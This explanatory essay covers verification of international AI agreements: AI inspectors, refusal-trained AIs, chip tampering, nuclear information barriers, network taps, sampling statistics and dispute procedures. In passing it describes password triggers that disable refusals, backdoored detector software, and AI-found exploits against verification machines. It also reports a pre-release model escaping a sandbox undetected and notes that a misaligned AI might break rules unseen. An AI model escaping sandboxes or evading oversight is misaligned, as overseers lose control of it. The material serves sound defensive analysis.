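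Deadlocks can also leak secrets, because the verifier's inspector can disagree on purpose, so the parties must tolerate very few faults. If an inspector could remember a secret from one check to the next, a single fault in 1,000 checks could leak about 10 bits, because the inspector could choose which check to fail.

Using separate inspectors would also put a country with weaker AI models at a disadvantage, because its inspector would be worse at catching violations than its rival's. It could borrow a stronger model from its rival, but it might then suspect that the model secretly favoured its maker, which is the problem separate inspectors were meant to avoid.

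### A third country's model

A third inspector could break the deadlock if two votes were enough. But if each rival's inspector always sided with its owner, the third would decide every disputed case, and the rivals would again be relying on a single model, although neither had made it. A majority vote would also let the other two inspectors release a result over the prover's objection. This is tolerable if the result is one agreed word, but much less so if it includes any of the evidence.

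*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate. A third country's model would meet that standard for both rivals. But if the third country built it from an American or Chinese model, it could inherit a secret loyalty. If the country trained it from scratch, it might not be capable enough to inspect the work. Both rivals would also have a strong motive to corrupt the model, and the third country could have interests of its own. The rivals would still have to vet the model, but each would have less reason to assume that its maker favoured the other.

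### AIs that refuse to break agreements

Another proposal by Scher and Thiergart, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would make violations harder to carry out, whereas inspectors try to catch them. If AIs do much of a country's research, a secret project will need their help, so countries could agree to train their AIs to refuse to help break international agreements. Developers already train models to refuse other harmful requests.

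Scher and Thiergart rate the feasibility of making an AI keep to an agreement as medium but perhaps very difficult, and estimate that it would take "1–100? years". In 2024 they thought that a large research effort could, within a few years, make the models of the time resist attempts to talk them out of their rules. For much more capable systems, they compare the task to the alignment problem. The AI would have to keep to the agreement when nobody was watching and in situations nobody had tested, and tests cannot yet reliably show what a model is inclined to do.

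In one respect this is harder than aligning an AI with its developer, because the developer may want the training to fail. It could add a password that switches the refusals off, or retrain the model after the inspectors leave. Scher and Thiergart note that most research on preventing such retraining considers attackers with less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. A state might secretly use more than 100% of that amount. Each country would need evidence of how its rival trained its models, and assurance that it was still using those models. That would again mean re-running parts of the training, and granting the access needed to do so.

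The rules of an agreement also change. A ban on making biological weapons can stay the same for decades, but a limit on AI training may need frequent revision. The AI would have to accept genuine amendments and reject forged ones. If it relied only on its own government to tell it what the agreement said, the rival would have little reason to trust its refusals. If it also required the rival's approval, its government would have given a foreign power some control over the government's own AIs. Scher and Thiergart similarly expect countries to hesitate because such a model might not put national interests first.

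They still think the idea may be worth pursuing, because it could take little effort to implement and might help even if it were unreliable. An AI that refused some requests could slow a secret project down, but its refusals would not alert the other country unless the AI or a witness reported what was happening.

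## Checking hardware when neither side trusts the other's chips

Every AI inspector runs on a chip, and a tampered chip could change the inspector's verdict or copy what it reads. Sealed environments and re-runs of training have the same weakness. A component is mutually trusted if both rivals rely on it, and unilaterally trusted if only the side that made it does. A mutually trusted chip in every data centre would solve much of the problem. But nuclear arms-control engineers have had little success building far simpler electronics that both sides would trust, despite trying since the early 1990s.

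### Why nobody can prove a chip clean

A leading AI chip has tens of billions of transistors spread over dozens of layers. Harack, Trager and colleagues write in *Verification for International AI Governance* that nobody knows how to image all the layers without destroying the chip. An inspector could in theory photograph the top layer, strip it off and photograph the next, but the resulting map would reveal little about the chips still in use, because there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical.

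Destroying a sample of chips to inspect it helps only against widespread tampering. If a state doctored 100 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who destroyed 300 at random would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, but only a 3% chance if the state had doctored a single chip. Hiding a large training run would probably take many doctored chips, but one might be enough to steal data from nearby machines.

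Cankaya's working paper, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, cites a form of chip tampering that changes only the dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. Because it adds no circuitry and leaves the layout unchanged, it is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope.

The two sides could instead watch the chips being made, but this would reveal trade secrets that give Nvidia, which designs leading AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them, part of their lead. Their governments would also treat the disclosure as a security risk. Inspectors can reliably image older chips that have a single layer and much larger parts, but these are far too slow to train advanced AI.

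### The H20 dispute

China has already objected to an American chip on these grounds. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market to comply with US export controls. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors that could let someone track the chips or shut them down remotely. The regulator pointed to calls by US lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress that May, would have required exporters to build in a way to check the chips' location.

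Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence that they did, but Chinese authorities discouraged companies from buying the H20, and in August Nvidia told suppliers to pause work on it. The authorities also wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, so fear of a backdoor may not have been their main reason for discouraging purchases. Still, the regulator could act on suspicion without evidence, and Nvidia had no way to prove that the H20 was free of backdoors and kill switches.

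Even an honest location check can be a threat because, as Harack and colleagues warn, a precise one could expose military sites. A less precise check would reduce the danger, or each state could take public responsibility for the chips inside its borders and accept inspections when challenged. The American proposals were for a control that one country would impose on another. China might be less suspicious of a jointly designed control, but it would still want to know what else the chip could do.

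### What three decades of warhead inspection produced

Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. Measuring a warhead's radiation can confirm that it is genuine, but the full measurement would also reveal design secrets. Engineers developed information barriers, devices that take the measurement and show the inspector only whether the warhead passed. The host country must be sure the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be sure its result is correct.

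Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States built one of the first such systems, CIVET, in the early 1990s to measure the energies of a warhead's gamma rays. *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements* (Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues, 2001) describes a computer with no operating system and no memory except four removable cards. One card held the agreed program. The inspecting side supplied another, which held check codes, and the processor stopped if the program did not match them. To check the chips, inspectors would choose some at random from a large batch and test them to destruction. According to *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification* (1999), CIVET checked warheads and their components in several US government exercises and demonstrations.

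Sandia National Laboratories followed with TRIS, which confirms that a warhead is of the type its owner declared. Seager, Mitchell and colleagues (2001), in *Trusted Radiation Identification System*, explain that it first records the gamma rays of a reference item as a template. It then sorts a later item's gamma rays into 17 energy bands and calculates a score:

score = average of (item − template)² / expected variance

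A score below 4 counts as a match, so the typical difference can be up to about twice the expected variation.

Inside TRIS, a steel plate separates the processor that handles the secret measurement from the one that runs the inspector's screen. Once measuring begins, the processors exchange only code numbers, sent as light through pinholes in the plate, and each number calls up a fixed message. A malfunction in one processor therefore cannot put the secret measurement on the screen.

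The host supplies the machine because protecting its warhead secrets takes priority, so the inspector has to trust a device built by the side being inspected. The Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) gives the inspector two main ways to check the device. The inspector can type in a key and compare the resulting hash of the software with one from an identical machine known to be correct. The inspector can also scan the welded steel case, because the crystal pattern in its welds is unique. *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)* (Seager 2007) describes tests in which the scans revealed holes that engineers had drilled and then plugged or welded shut.

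The first TRIS still had gaps. Weber, Strother and colleagues reported in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the device for turning the detector's signals into a spectrum sat outside the protected case, and that one chip inside the case held data the software check did not cover.

In an analysis included in the paper by Vanier and colleagues, Russian experts who studied CIVET considered how a cheat might attack such a system. The cheat could disguise memory chips as capacitors and power them with a hidden battery. Altered software could contain a backdoor with a physical trigger, giving a false answer whenever it detected a small radioactive label on the object.

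Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, built a similar attack. In their scenario, a host removes 10% of a warhead's radioactive material and changes the detector's software to count 10% of the gamma rays twice. The detector then reports about 99% of the count from the intact warhead (0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99). The software change takes effect only during the hour of the inspection. It affects a library that the main program loads, so a hash of the program itself would not reveal it.

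Their defence is for the inspector to run the detector on a secret, random series of settings, including false dates and times, before handing it to the host. When the detector comes back, the inspector repeats the series and looks for differences beyond ordinary measurement noise. This caught both attacks they tried. But the inspector must know that the detector is clean at the first run, which is hard to ensure if the host built it.

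*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* reports that no information barrier had won wide acceptance after almost thirty years of such work. The paper's prototype uses the 6502, a 1970s processor whose designers had no reason to sabotage warhead inspections decades later. Other researchers have avoided electronics. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used non-electronic neutron detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. In *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections*, Philippe and d'Errico (2020) made the sensor material hard to fake, because a cheater can alter electronics below the level of the transistor.

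Nuclear treaties succeeded anyway, largely by measuring simpler things. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds no known major failure in the strongest verification systems that states put into wide use. Inspections under the US-Russian treaties mostly involved simple measurements. Under New START, inspectors could use only basic neutron counters, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. The host received the equipment 30 days early and could spend eight hours examining it with an inspector present. Vavrek and colleagues say that checks on the counters' software were minimal.

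An AI agreement could use similarly simple measurements to count data centres or estimate their total computation. Cankaya expects these measurements to be too coarse for rules about which models run and what people use them for.

### A guard beside each chip, or a building both sides watch

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a design called FlexHEG that places a second, simpler processor beside each AI chip, with both inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This "guarantee processor" has access to all data entering or leaving the AI chip, and can encrypt it and sign records of it. Its software could also enforce rules on the chip. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that the guarantee processor must be fast enough to carry out its checks, resist attackers who get through the enclosure, and have a reliable clock for rules that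 depend on time.

In some versions, neither side has to trust the AI chip, which can remain fast and secret, but both still have to trust the guarantee processor. Its designers want it to be open source, but checking a scan of a chip's layout against the published design is an open problem, according to Baker and colleagues. The owner would also have years of physical access to the enclosures, and Harack and colleagues consider tamper resistance very difficult to achieve against a state with time and money.

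Enforcement adds another reason for suspicion, because a device that can block forbidden training might also block everything else in a crisis. A government that objected to an alleged off switch in the H20 is unlikely to accept a declared one unless it shares control. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

Harack and colleagues would instead move the most sensitive checks to a single data centre that both sides have verified, preferably in a neutral country. The prover's own data centre would produce commitments to its work, using either secure features in existing AI chips or new devices on the network. The prover would later send selected records to the shared data centre. Agreed programs there would check that the records matched the commitments and that the recorded work complied with the rules, and would release only the results.

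Both sides would help build and guard the shared building, and nothing could enter or leave unless both agreed. Each might also keep the right to wipe or destroy the computers if it feared a raid. One building is much easier to watch than thousands of enclosures, but it would put both sides' secrets in one place. Harack and colleagues say that some of the building's security problems have no publicly known robust solution, and they call its feasibility a major crux for AI verification. Relying on existing chips is also risky because Nvidia did not design the secure mode of its Hopper chips to resist sophisticated physical attacks.

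If the two sides cannot agree on a trusted network device, Harack and colleagues suggest that they install two or more independent ones and compare the devices' commitments. Cankaya bases a whole system on this idea.

### One request through the low-trust design

Suppose China is the prover and the United States is the verifier. A user asks a chatbot in a Chinese data centre to fix some code. The request arrives by optical fibre, mixed with other traffic, and a splitter sends a copy of the light to a network tap that the Americans supplied. The tap cannot detect where one request ends and the next begins. It hashes the traffic in fixed groups of packets and sends out only the hashes. When the chatbot answers, the tap hashes the answer too.

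China does not trust the tap, so it calculates the same hashes from its own copy of the traffic and compares them with the ones the tap sent. The tap could hide information in the last few digits of a timestamp, so it adds none, and each country records for itself when the hashes arrive. China stores the traffic and writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which request. So far the Americans have only the hashes, and they cannot learn anything about the request from them.

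Months later, the Americans choose some hashes at random, which happen to cover the request. They send their challenge over a one-way link into a sealed room in the Chinese data centre. China must supply the matching traffic, along with the model and the details needed to run it again. If any traffic is missing or does not match its hash, China fails the challenge.

Each of the three computers in the sealed room (China's, the United States' and the third party's) reassembles the request and answer, then runs the declared model on the request to see whether it gives the same answer. A different model would almost certainly have produced different text. An AI inspector then judges whether the use was permitted. If the three verdicts match and show no problem, the Americans may receive no more than the hashes they asked about.

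Running a large model takes fast chips, and nobody can inspect those. Cankaya therefore divides the job between two machines. A small, trusted "instructor" gives the request to a fast, untrusted "executor" but withholds the recorded answer. Without that answer, the executor cannot fake a match, so it has to do the calculation. When China is checking an American data centre, China's instructor could even use Nvidia chips for the calculation.

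Each side still needs some electronics it can trust on its own, which is easier than agreeing on a shared chip but still difficult. Even a tap needs a sophisticated processor to turn light into bits, and Cankaya says that securing the supply of such processors for a single country's security agencies takes years and expensive infrastructure.

### Why simple optical parts can be enough

The two sides can check each other's computers only if both sides see the same signals. The parts they must inspect together are therefore those that route the signals, and most of these are simple enough to inspect.

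A basic optical splitter consists of strands of glass fused together, so that light entering one leaves through two. It has no logic or memory, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that isn't enough, either side can remove a splitter without warning and take it to a laboratory. A one-way link can have a laser but no receiver at one end, and a receiver but no laser at the other.

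The American device could still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. To prevent this, Chinese equipment converts the signal to electricity and sends it on as new light, using its own timing. The Chinese equipment could alter the message, so another splitter returns a copy to the American device, which compares it with the original. With both checks in place, neither side has to trust the other's electronics.

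These checks are useless if data can get around the glass, so both sides must also inspect the enclosures and cables and watch for hidden transmitters. Cankaya assumes continuous monitoring by cameras, sensors or guards. A Chinese operator might try to smuggle data past the tap by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya would aim to keep such leaks below a few thousand bits per second rather than stop every bit. At 1,000 bits per second, copying a model with a trillion 16-bit weights would take about 500 years. But the same leak could carry about 60 word fragments per second, enough for a secret conversation with a chatbot.

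The sealed room needs much stricter protection because the American computer inside it reads Chinese secrets, and even a few leaked bits could matter. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, which are far easier to guard than a whole data centre.

| Design | What both sides must trust | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FlexHEG | The guarantee processor and its enclosure | Proving that each device matches its design and that its owner has not opened it |
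| Mutually verified data centre | The building, its computers and its guards | Protecting both sides' secrets in one place |
| Low-trust design | Splitters, one-way links and physical barriers | Making sure that no data goes around them |

### What remains unbuilt

A simplified version of Cankaya's design is called the "Glass Perimeter" because the boundary between the two sides is made of glass. It treats each answer as a separate file with its own hash, whereas Cankaya's tap hashes an undivided stream. This makes the design easier to follow, but the tap has to recognise separate answers, so it is more complicated and harder to secure. The Glass Perimeter also normally uses only the two rivals' computers in the sealed room, though it may add a neutral one if they disagree.

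The proposal is optimistic that most of the remaining work is engineering with existing technology. Cankaya mostly agrees about the parts but lists a good deal that nobody has yet built or tested as a system:

- The tap needs an "active warden", a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic. The most advanced one so far runs on a reprogrammable switch, and a treaty would probably need one built into fixed circuits.
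- Engineers are still finding out whether simple splitters work on the fastest links inside AI clusters.
- Nobody has measured in enough detail what traffic enters and leaves an AI data centre, and the cost of the taps depends on it.
- The parties have no agreed way to install the verifier's devices, supply them with power or let them raise an alarm.

Training is harder to check than answering requests. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, so the taps must either surround the whole cluster or copy data from much faster internal links. The Glass Perimeter proposal suggests a way around this for some newer training methods, in which separate groups of chips work alone for long periods and exchange results only occasionally. A verifier might re-run one group's work, but the re-run would have to match the original bit for bit. These methods also make it easier to spread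 a secret training run over several small sites.

Zero-knowledge proofs could one day replace the sealed room, so that no American computer would need to read Chinese data, but they are still slow. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one AI chip to prove a single pass of a fairly small language model over 2,048 word fragments. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until researchers make substantial progress.

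### When an AI can break into the defences

Cankaya assumes that both states have the world's most advanced hacking abilities, with AI to help them. Models can already get past some software barriers. In the UK AI Security Institute's sandbox experiment, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off often escaped the weakest sandbox without setting off an alarm.

A sealed room with no outside connection is much harder to attack than a weak sandbox. But the room has to accept files from the prover, and a malicious file could exploit a flaw in the program that opens it. A state could also build a replica of the room and have its AIs attack the replica in private until an attack worked. That possibility weakens any defence that relies on complicated software that nobody has broken so far.

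Using several different computers helps less when AI makes flaws easy to find. To get a false "compliant" verdict, a cheating prover would have to corrupt both the verifier's computer and the third party's, since it already controls its own. If it had an independent 10% chance of finding a usable flaw in each, it could corrupt both 1% of the time. If better AI raised each chance to 80%, the prover could corrupt both 64% of the time. These figures are illustrative, and a failed attempt might expose the prover.

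Cankaya's taps are less exposed to attack, because they do one fixed job and nobody can reprogram them. For the small trusted computers, Cankaya favours formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program or circuit does what its specification requires. An attacker cannot find a flaw that the proof has ruled out, however capable its AI. The proof does not cover mistakes in the specification or tampering with the physical chip. Formal verification is also practical only for very simple machines, and the AI inspector and the software that re-runs models are much too complicated.

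The same AIs can help defenders find flaws. Before either government relied on the system, the two could have their best models attack a shared replica, then fix any flaws the models found. But a government that found a flaw in its rival's computer would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

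## From a detected anomaly to a finding both sides accept

Suppose that, once the sealed room is running, the re-run of an answer from a Chinese data centre does not match the recorded one. China may have used a different model from the one it declared, but it is also possible that a cosmic ray flipped a bit in memory or a technician wrote down the wrong software version. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* points out that a mismatch does not reveal its cause. China could therefore blame a fault to hide cheating, and an American official who dislikes the agreement could call a real fault a violation.

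### When cheating does not pay

Cryptographers have traditionally planned either for participants who follow the rules while trying to learn each other's secrets, or for participants who may break the rules in any way. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, Aumann and Lindell (2010) added a third kind, who will cheat but does not want to be caught. They thought this described how people behave in much of business, politics and diplomacy.

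The protocols detect an attempt to cheat with at least a chosen probability, called the deterrence factor. Accepting less than certainty saves a lot of computation. In one protocol, one side prepares several encrypted copies of a calculation, and the other opens all but one to check them. If a second safeguard is set to match, the deterrence factor is 50% with three copies and about 90% with ten.

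Cankaya applies the idea to states. Cheating does not pay if

chance of being caught × cost of being caught > gain from cheating

If a country would gain 10 from a secret training run and lose 100 if caught, any chance of detection above 10% is enough to deter it. This reasoning fails for a country that expects its secret project to win before anyone can respond, because being caught would then do it very little harm. It may also fail for a misaligned AI that breaks the rules without its operators' knowledge. A reader of Cankaya's draft commented that such an AI might not care about a future in which it has been caught.

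The cost of being caught also depends on who believes the accusation. In Aumann and Lindell's model, the victim knows that the other side cheated but cannot convince anyone else, since it could have forged the evidence. Asharov and Orlandi, in *Calling out Cheaters*, give the victim a certificate that any third party can check and that nobody can forge against an innocent participant. They also work out how much detection a protocol then needs:

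chance of detection > (undetected payoff − honest payoff) / (undetected payoff − caught payoff)

Suppose honesty is worth 10 to a country and undetected cheating is worth 15. If the country cheats and only its rival finds out, it ends up with 5. If the whole world finds out and other countries impose sanctions, it ends up with −35. To deter cheating, the chance of detection must be above 5/10, or 50%, if only the rival would find out, and above 5/50, or 10%, if the whole world would.

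Now suppose a tool detects 95% of violations, but the accused can explain away nine out of ten detections without penalty. A violation then has only a 9.5% chance of leading to a finding that other countries believe, which is too low to deter even with sanctions. In practice, an explanation that satisfies other countries may not satisfy the rival, which can always respond by resuming its own development. That would penalize the accused, but it would also end the agreement, possibly because a faulty memory chip caused a false alarm.

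### Sampling and false alarms

Random checks catch widespread cheating among workloads just as they catch widespread tampering among chips. If a fraction *f* of a data centre's workloads break the rules, *n* randomly chosen ones are all innocent with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one violation is therefore

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 1% of workloads break the rules, 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). If 0.1% do, 300 checks have only a 26% chance, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. The total number of workloads hardly matters, so a huge data centre needs about as many checks as a small one.

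But even a small fraction of requests can be a lot of cheating. Cankaya considers a fleet of 200,000 AI chips that handles 17 billion requests a day. About 11,000 checks in a day with no violations found would give 95% confidence that at most 0.028% of the requests broke the rules. That could still be nearly five million forbidden requests a day. A country that broke the rules at a tenth of that rate would have about a one-in-four chance of being caught each day, and a 95% chance of being caught within ten days.

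All of this assumes that a cheating prover cannot keep violations out of the sample. The prover must be unable to predict which records the verifier will choose, and the records must cover everything the chips did. Random checks at declared data centres cannot find a training run at a secret one. The verifier must also recognise violations in the records it checks. If an AI inspector misses half of them, the verifier needs about twice as many checks.

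More checks produce more false alarms. A verifier that makes a million checks a day, with a false alarm rate of one in a million, will raise about one false alarm a day against a country that is keeping every rule. Few agreements could survive if each alarm counted as a violation.

A cheat can also hide among the false alarms. Readers of Cankaya's draft objected that AI inspectors would raise so many that the verifier would learn to dismiss them. The amount of cheating that could go unnoticed depends on how precisely the two sides know the normal false-alarm rate. Suppose inspectors make a million checks a day, as in Cankaya's fleet, and wrongly flag one in a thousand, raising 1,000 false alarms a day. If the two sides know this rate only to within 10%, a cheat could add 100 genuine alarms a day without standing out, which corresponds to about 1.7 million forbidden requests. If the false-alarm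 rate were one in a million, with the same 10% uncertainty, the figure would be about 1,700.

The two sides need to measure the false-alarm rate together before either accuses the other. Otherwise each has an obvious reason to dispute the rate later. Cankaya also wants testing to identify the typical false alarms and their causes, but leaves open what an investigation should involve, because that is partly a political question.

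### Three inspections or seven

The American and Soviet dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year grew out of the same problem. An underground explosion shakes the ground much as an earthquake does. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain that in 1958 experts accepted only one way to tell them apart. An explosion pushes outwards, so the ground at every distant station should first move up, while in an earthquake it should first move down at some stations. Western experts pointed out that a host country could make an upward movement look like a downward one by switching a few wires, so they would not rely on stations run by the country under suspicion.

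The experts, meeting in Geneva, agreed on a network that would identify about 90% of events at least as strong as a five-kiloton explosion. The rest would need inspections. Soviet experts expected about 20 unidentified events a year, and American experts about 100. The West wanted every unidentified event to lead to an inspection. The Soviet Union wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member.

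Over the next few years the argument narrowed to how many inspections to allow each year. The United States had first asked for 18 to 20 and lowered this to between 8 and 10 by January 1963, according to the Federation of American Scientists. It then came down to seven. Khrushchev offered two or three, and said that any more would amount to spying. The two sides even disagreed about what had already been offered. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Soviet officials came away from informal talks with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, believing that he would accept two to four. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten.

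The number meant little without an agreed count of suspicious events. On the 1958 estimates, seven inspections would have covered 7% of the events that the Americans expected, while three would have covered 15% of those that the Soviets expected. Each side could think its own figure reasonable. (Later data changed the estimates, and an inspecting country would have picked the most suspicious events rather than choosing at random.)

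Better science did not settle the dispute, because each side could use the corrections against the other. When the United States reduced its demand, the Soviet negotiator Fedorenko replied that halving the quota proved the original had no foundation, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*. In March, Romania's delegate quoted American politicians who had admitted to errors in the earthquake figures, including a "monumental" one, and called the science a screen for political aims. An accuser that honestly corrects its false-alarm rate can expect its rival to use the correction against it.

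American opponents of a ban argued that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. Daley describes the method as real, but says its usefulness depended on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction. Opponents chose the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as reason to reject a ban.

At the same March meeting, the United States tried to answer a question from its own secretary of state, Dean Rusk, about the number of inspections: "the number of what?" The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the One Hundred and Eighth Meeting* (1963) sets out the proposed procedure:

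1. The accusing side locates a suspicious event using data from at least four seismic stations, and states that it does not meet agreed criteria for a natural one. Events deeper than 60 kilometres would not qualify.
2. The host country supplies data and an explanation.
3. If the accusing side is still not satisfied, it can use one of its seven yearly inspections.
4. A team that includes about 14 experts from the accusing side searches an area of up to 500 square kilometres, accompanied by observers from the host if the host wishes.
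5. The host can exclude a sensitive defence site. The accusing side can then cancel the inspection without losing it from its quota, and abuse of the exclusion is a reason to leave the treaty.

The Soviet Union had not replied to these terms, and in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where they did not need inspectors. They agreed on a text ten days after the final talks opened. But testing moved underground. Richards and Zavales count more than 1,500 underground explosions by six countries over the following three decades, although by the late 1960s seismology could do what the United States had wanted in 1963.

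An AI agreement could leave out whatever the parties cannot verify, such as research on algorithms. That might be the quickest way to get it signed, but the rivals would then have a strong reason to shift their competition to the areas it leaves out.

### Agreeing on the rules before the accusation

A guilty government will rarely confess, so acceptance of a finding has to come mostly from rules that both sides agreed to before either knew whom the rules would hurt. Daley wants the parties to settle in advance what counts as a significant breach and what follows from it. For a limit on training, they would have to decide how large an undeclared run the system must detect, how quickly it must do so, and how to add up the parts of a run split between several sites.

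Some rules can avoid arguments about intent. Under Cankaya's rule, a missing record fails the challenge whatever the reason, whereas a mismatch in a re-run only starts an investigation. Without the rule on missing records, a cheat that expected to fail a check could refuse to answer. Asharov and Orlandi's protocol solves the same problem by making each participant lock in its answers to every possible challenge before it learns which challenge the other side has chosen.

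But disks fail, so even the strict rule needs an allowance for lost records. If the parties let each other lose one record in 100,000, a cheat whose fleet handles 17 billion requests a day could delete the records of up to 170,000 forbidden requests a day and stay within the allowance. A smaller allowance leaves less room for cheating but makes honest operators spend more on storage and backups.

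When an alarm does need investigating, the accused should have a chance to clear itself with small disclosures before being asked for larger ones. It might first let both sides repeat the check on the same record. If the mismatch persists, it could open neighbouring records in the sealed room, then admit inspectors to the machines. Cankaya wants this kind of escalation to reliably establish whether the cause was error or malice. That is hard because some faults never recur, and a competent cheat will try to make a violation look like one of them.

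Repeating a check takes little effort and can remove most false alarms. If a second check clears all but one in a thousand of them, one false accusation a day becomes one every 1,000 days. Repetition works well for random faults such as flipped bits, but less well for an AI inspector's errors of judgement, because a second inspector may misread the same file in the same way. The two sides should therefore re-test with independently built software and let the accused side choose some of the tests.

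The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues gives a country accused of a violation 36 hours to acknowledge the concern and five days to explain. If the explanation fails, the accuser can request an inspection, and the accused must open the site within 24 hours of the request's approval. Each country has to accept at most 20 such inspections a year. If there were one false alarm a day, the earlier steps would have to settle at least 345 of the 365 alarms each year, even if there were no real violations.

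The draft's weakness is that an inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of itself. The American proposal of 1963 avoided this by letting the accusing side choose any qualifying event to inspect, up to a quota. A quota already limits how much an accuser can use inspections to spy or harass, which makes a veto harder to justify.

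### Evidence that others can check

The accuser also needs to convince countries that have not seen the evidence, especially if it wants them to join in sanctions. Publishing the evidence could expose the accused country's secrets or reveal how the accuser found the violation. Asharov and Orlandi designed their certificate to prove cheating without exposing the victim's private data. Kolesnikov and Malozemoff (2015), in *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free*, later made such proofs much more efficient.

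These certificates work when the rules are precise. A country could prove to anyone that a signed record does not match an earlier signed hash. It could not prove in the same way that a conversation with a chatbot was part of a weapons project, because somebody would have to read the conversation and judge its purpose. Findings would therefore be easier to defend under an agreement with precise rules, such as a list of permitted models, than under one that forbids certain purposes. But an agreement with only precise rules would miss forbidden uses of permitted models.

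Even solid proof of a violation may not show who was responsible. The chips in a secret data centre might belong to a company acting against its government's orders, or to another country using a front. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) models a defender that wants to punish only the guilty party but has an unreliable signal of who that is. If one potential attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others are then less likely to be punished if they attack, so they become more aggressive too. In an AI agreement with many members, one notorious cheat could draw suspicion away from the rest and make them more willing to cheat. The parties could reduce the problem by making each government responsible for every chip on its territory, whoever owns it.

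### What follows a finding

If the only penalty is ending the agreement, a country can safely commit small violations, because its rival will not want to restart the race over a few thousand forbidden requests. Daley therefore proposes graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspended access to each other's markets. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the council could require more monitoring, make a violator give up AI hardware, or call for sanctions.

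These are backed by the threat of force. The draft lets a country take "protective actions" on credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence in violation of the agreement. Such actions could include cyberattacks, seizing chips, or bombing a data centre. They are supposed to be a last resort. The country has to explain its purpose publicly, and the council reviews the action afterwards. Other members agree not to treat a measured action as aggression.

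The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the bombing of Iraq in 1998 and of Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. A threat of force might deter a smaller country outside the agreement, but between the United States and China it is much less believable and would be extremely dangerous to carry out. The council's veto adds to the danger, because a country that cannot get an inspection approved might treat the refusal itself as credible evidence and act on it. An inspection that the accused country cannot refuse would let both sides find out whether the accusation was true before anyone used force.

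If penalties were automatic, a cheater could not hope that its rival would ignore the violation. Scher and colleagues mention switches that would let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips if one of them left the agreement. They leave these switches out of their draft agreement because they prefer to keep deterrence to a minimum.

Rivals that already fear hidden off switches in each other's chips have good reasons to accept a detector but refuse an automatic shutdown. If the detector raises a false alarm, an innocent country has to explain itself, but an automatic shutdown could cut off its hospitals' AI services. An enemy could even hack the detector to trigger a shutdown. Governments also want to consider everything else going on between them when deciding how to respond to a violation, and an automatic penalty would prevent that.

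The parties could still make mild responses automatic. An unexplained mismatch might triple the number of checks at that data centre for a month, which would burden an honest operator fairly little and make continued cheating much riskier. *Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues) scored the verification rules of 31 arms control agreements, partly on whether inspections were automatic or could be delayed or refused. The highest scores went to agreements such as START I, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, and the paper attributes them more to political symmetry than to the danger of the weapons. Each superpower wanted to inspect the other and had something of its own to hide, so each had a reason to accept the same access it demanded.

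## Neutral third parties for rival firms and for rival states

During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missiles. Rival companies in the same country do not have to inspect each other, because their government can inspect them all.

### A regulator for rival firms

Carlsmith sketches how this could work for AI. Before a company takes a potentially dangerous step, it gives a government regulator a safety case, a documented argument that the step is safe enough, and the regulator decides whether the company may proceed. The safety case may contain the company's most valuable methods, but the regulator is not a competitor and can forbid its staff to pass them on. OpenAI and Anthropic would each only have to believe that the regulator was competent, kept secrets and treated both alike, and neither would have to trust the other or show it anything.

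A government can also compel companies to take part. Any one of five companies could block a voluntary agreement, but a law binds all five once a single government passes it. The government can demand records, question staff and prosecute anyone who lies. Carlsmith expects a serious legal ban to deter even secret research on algorithms, since governments already outlaw some research on pathogens and weapons.

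The regulator does not need powerful AI of its own, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building them. This keeps the power to approve AI separate from the power that comes with owning it.

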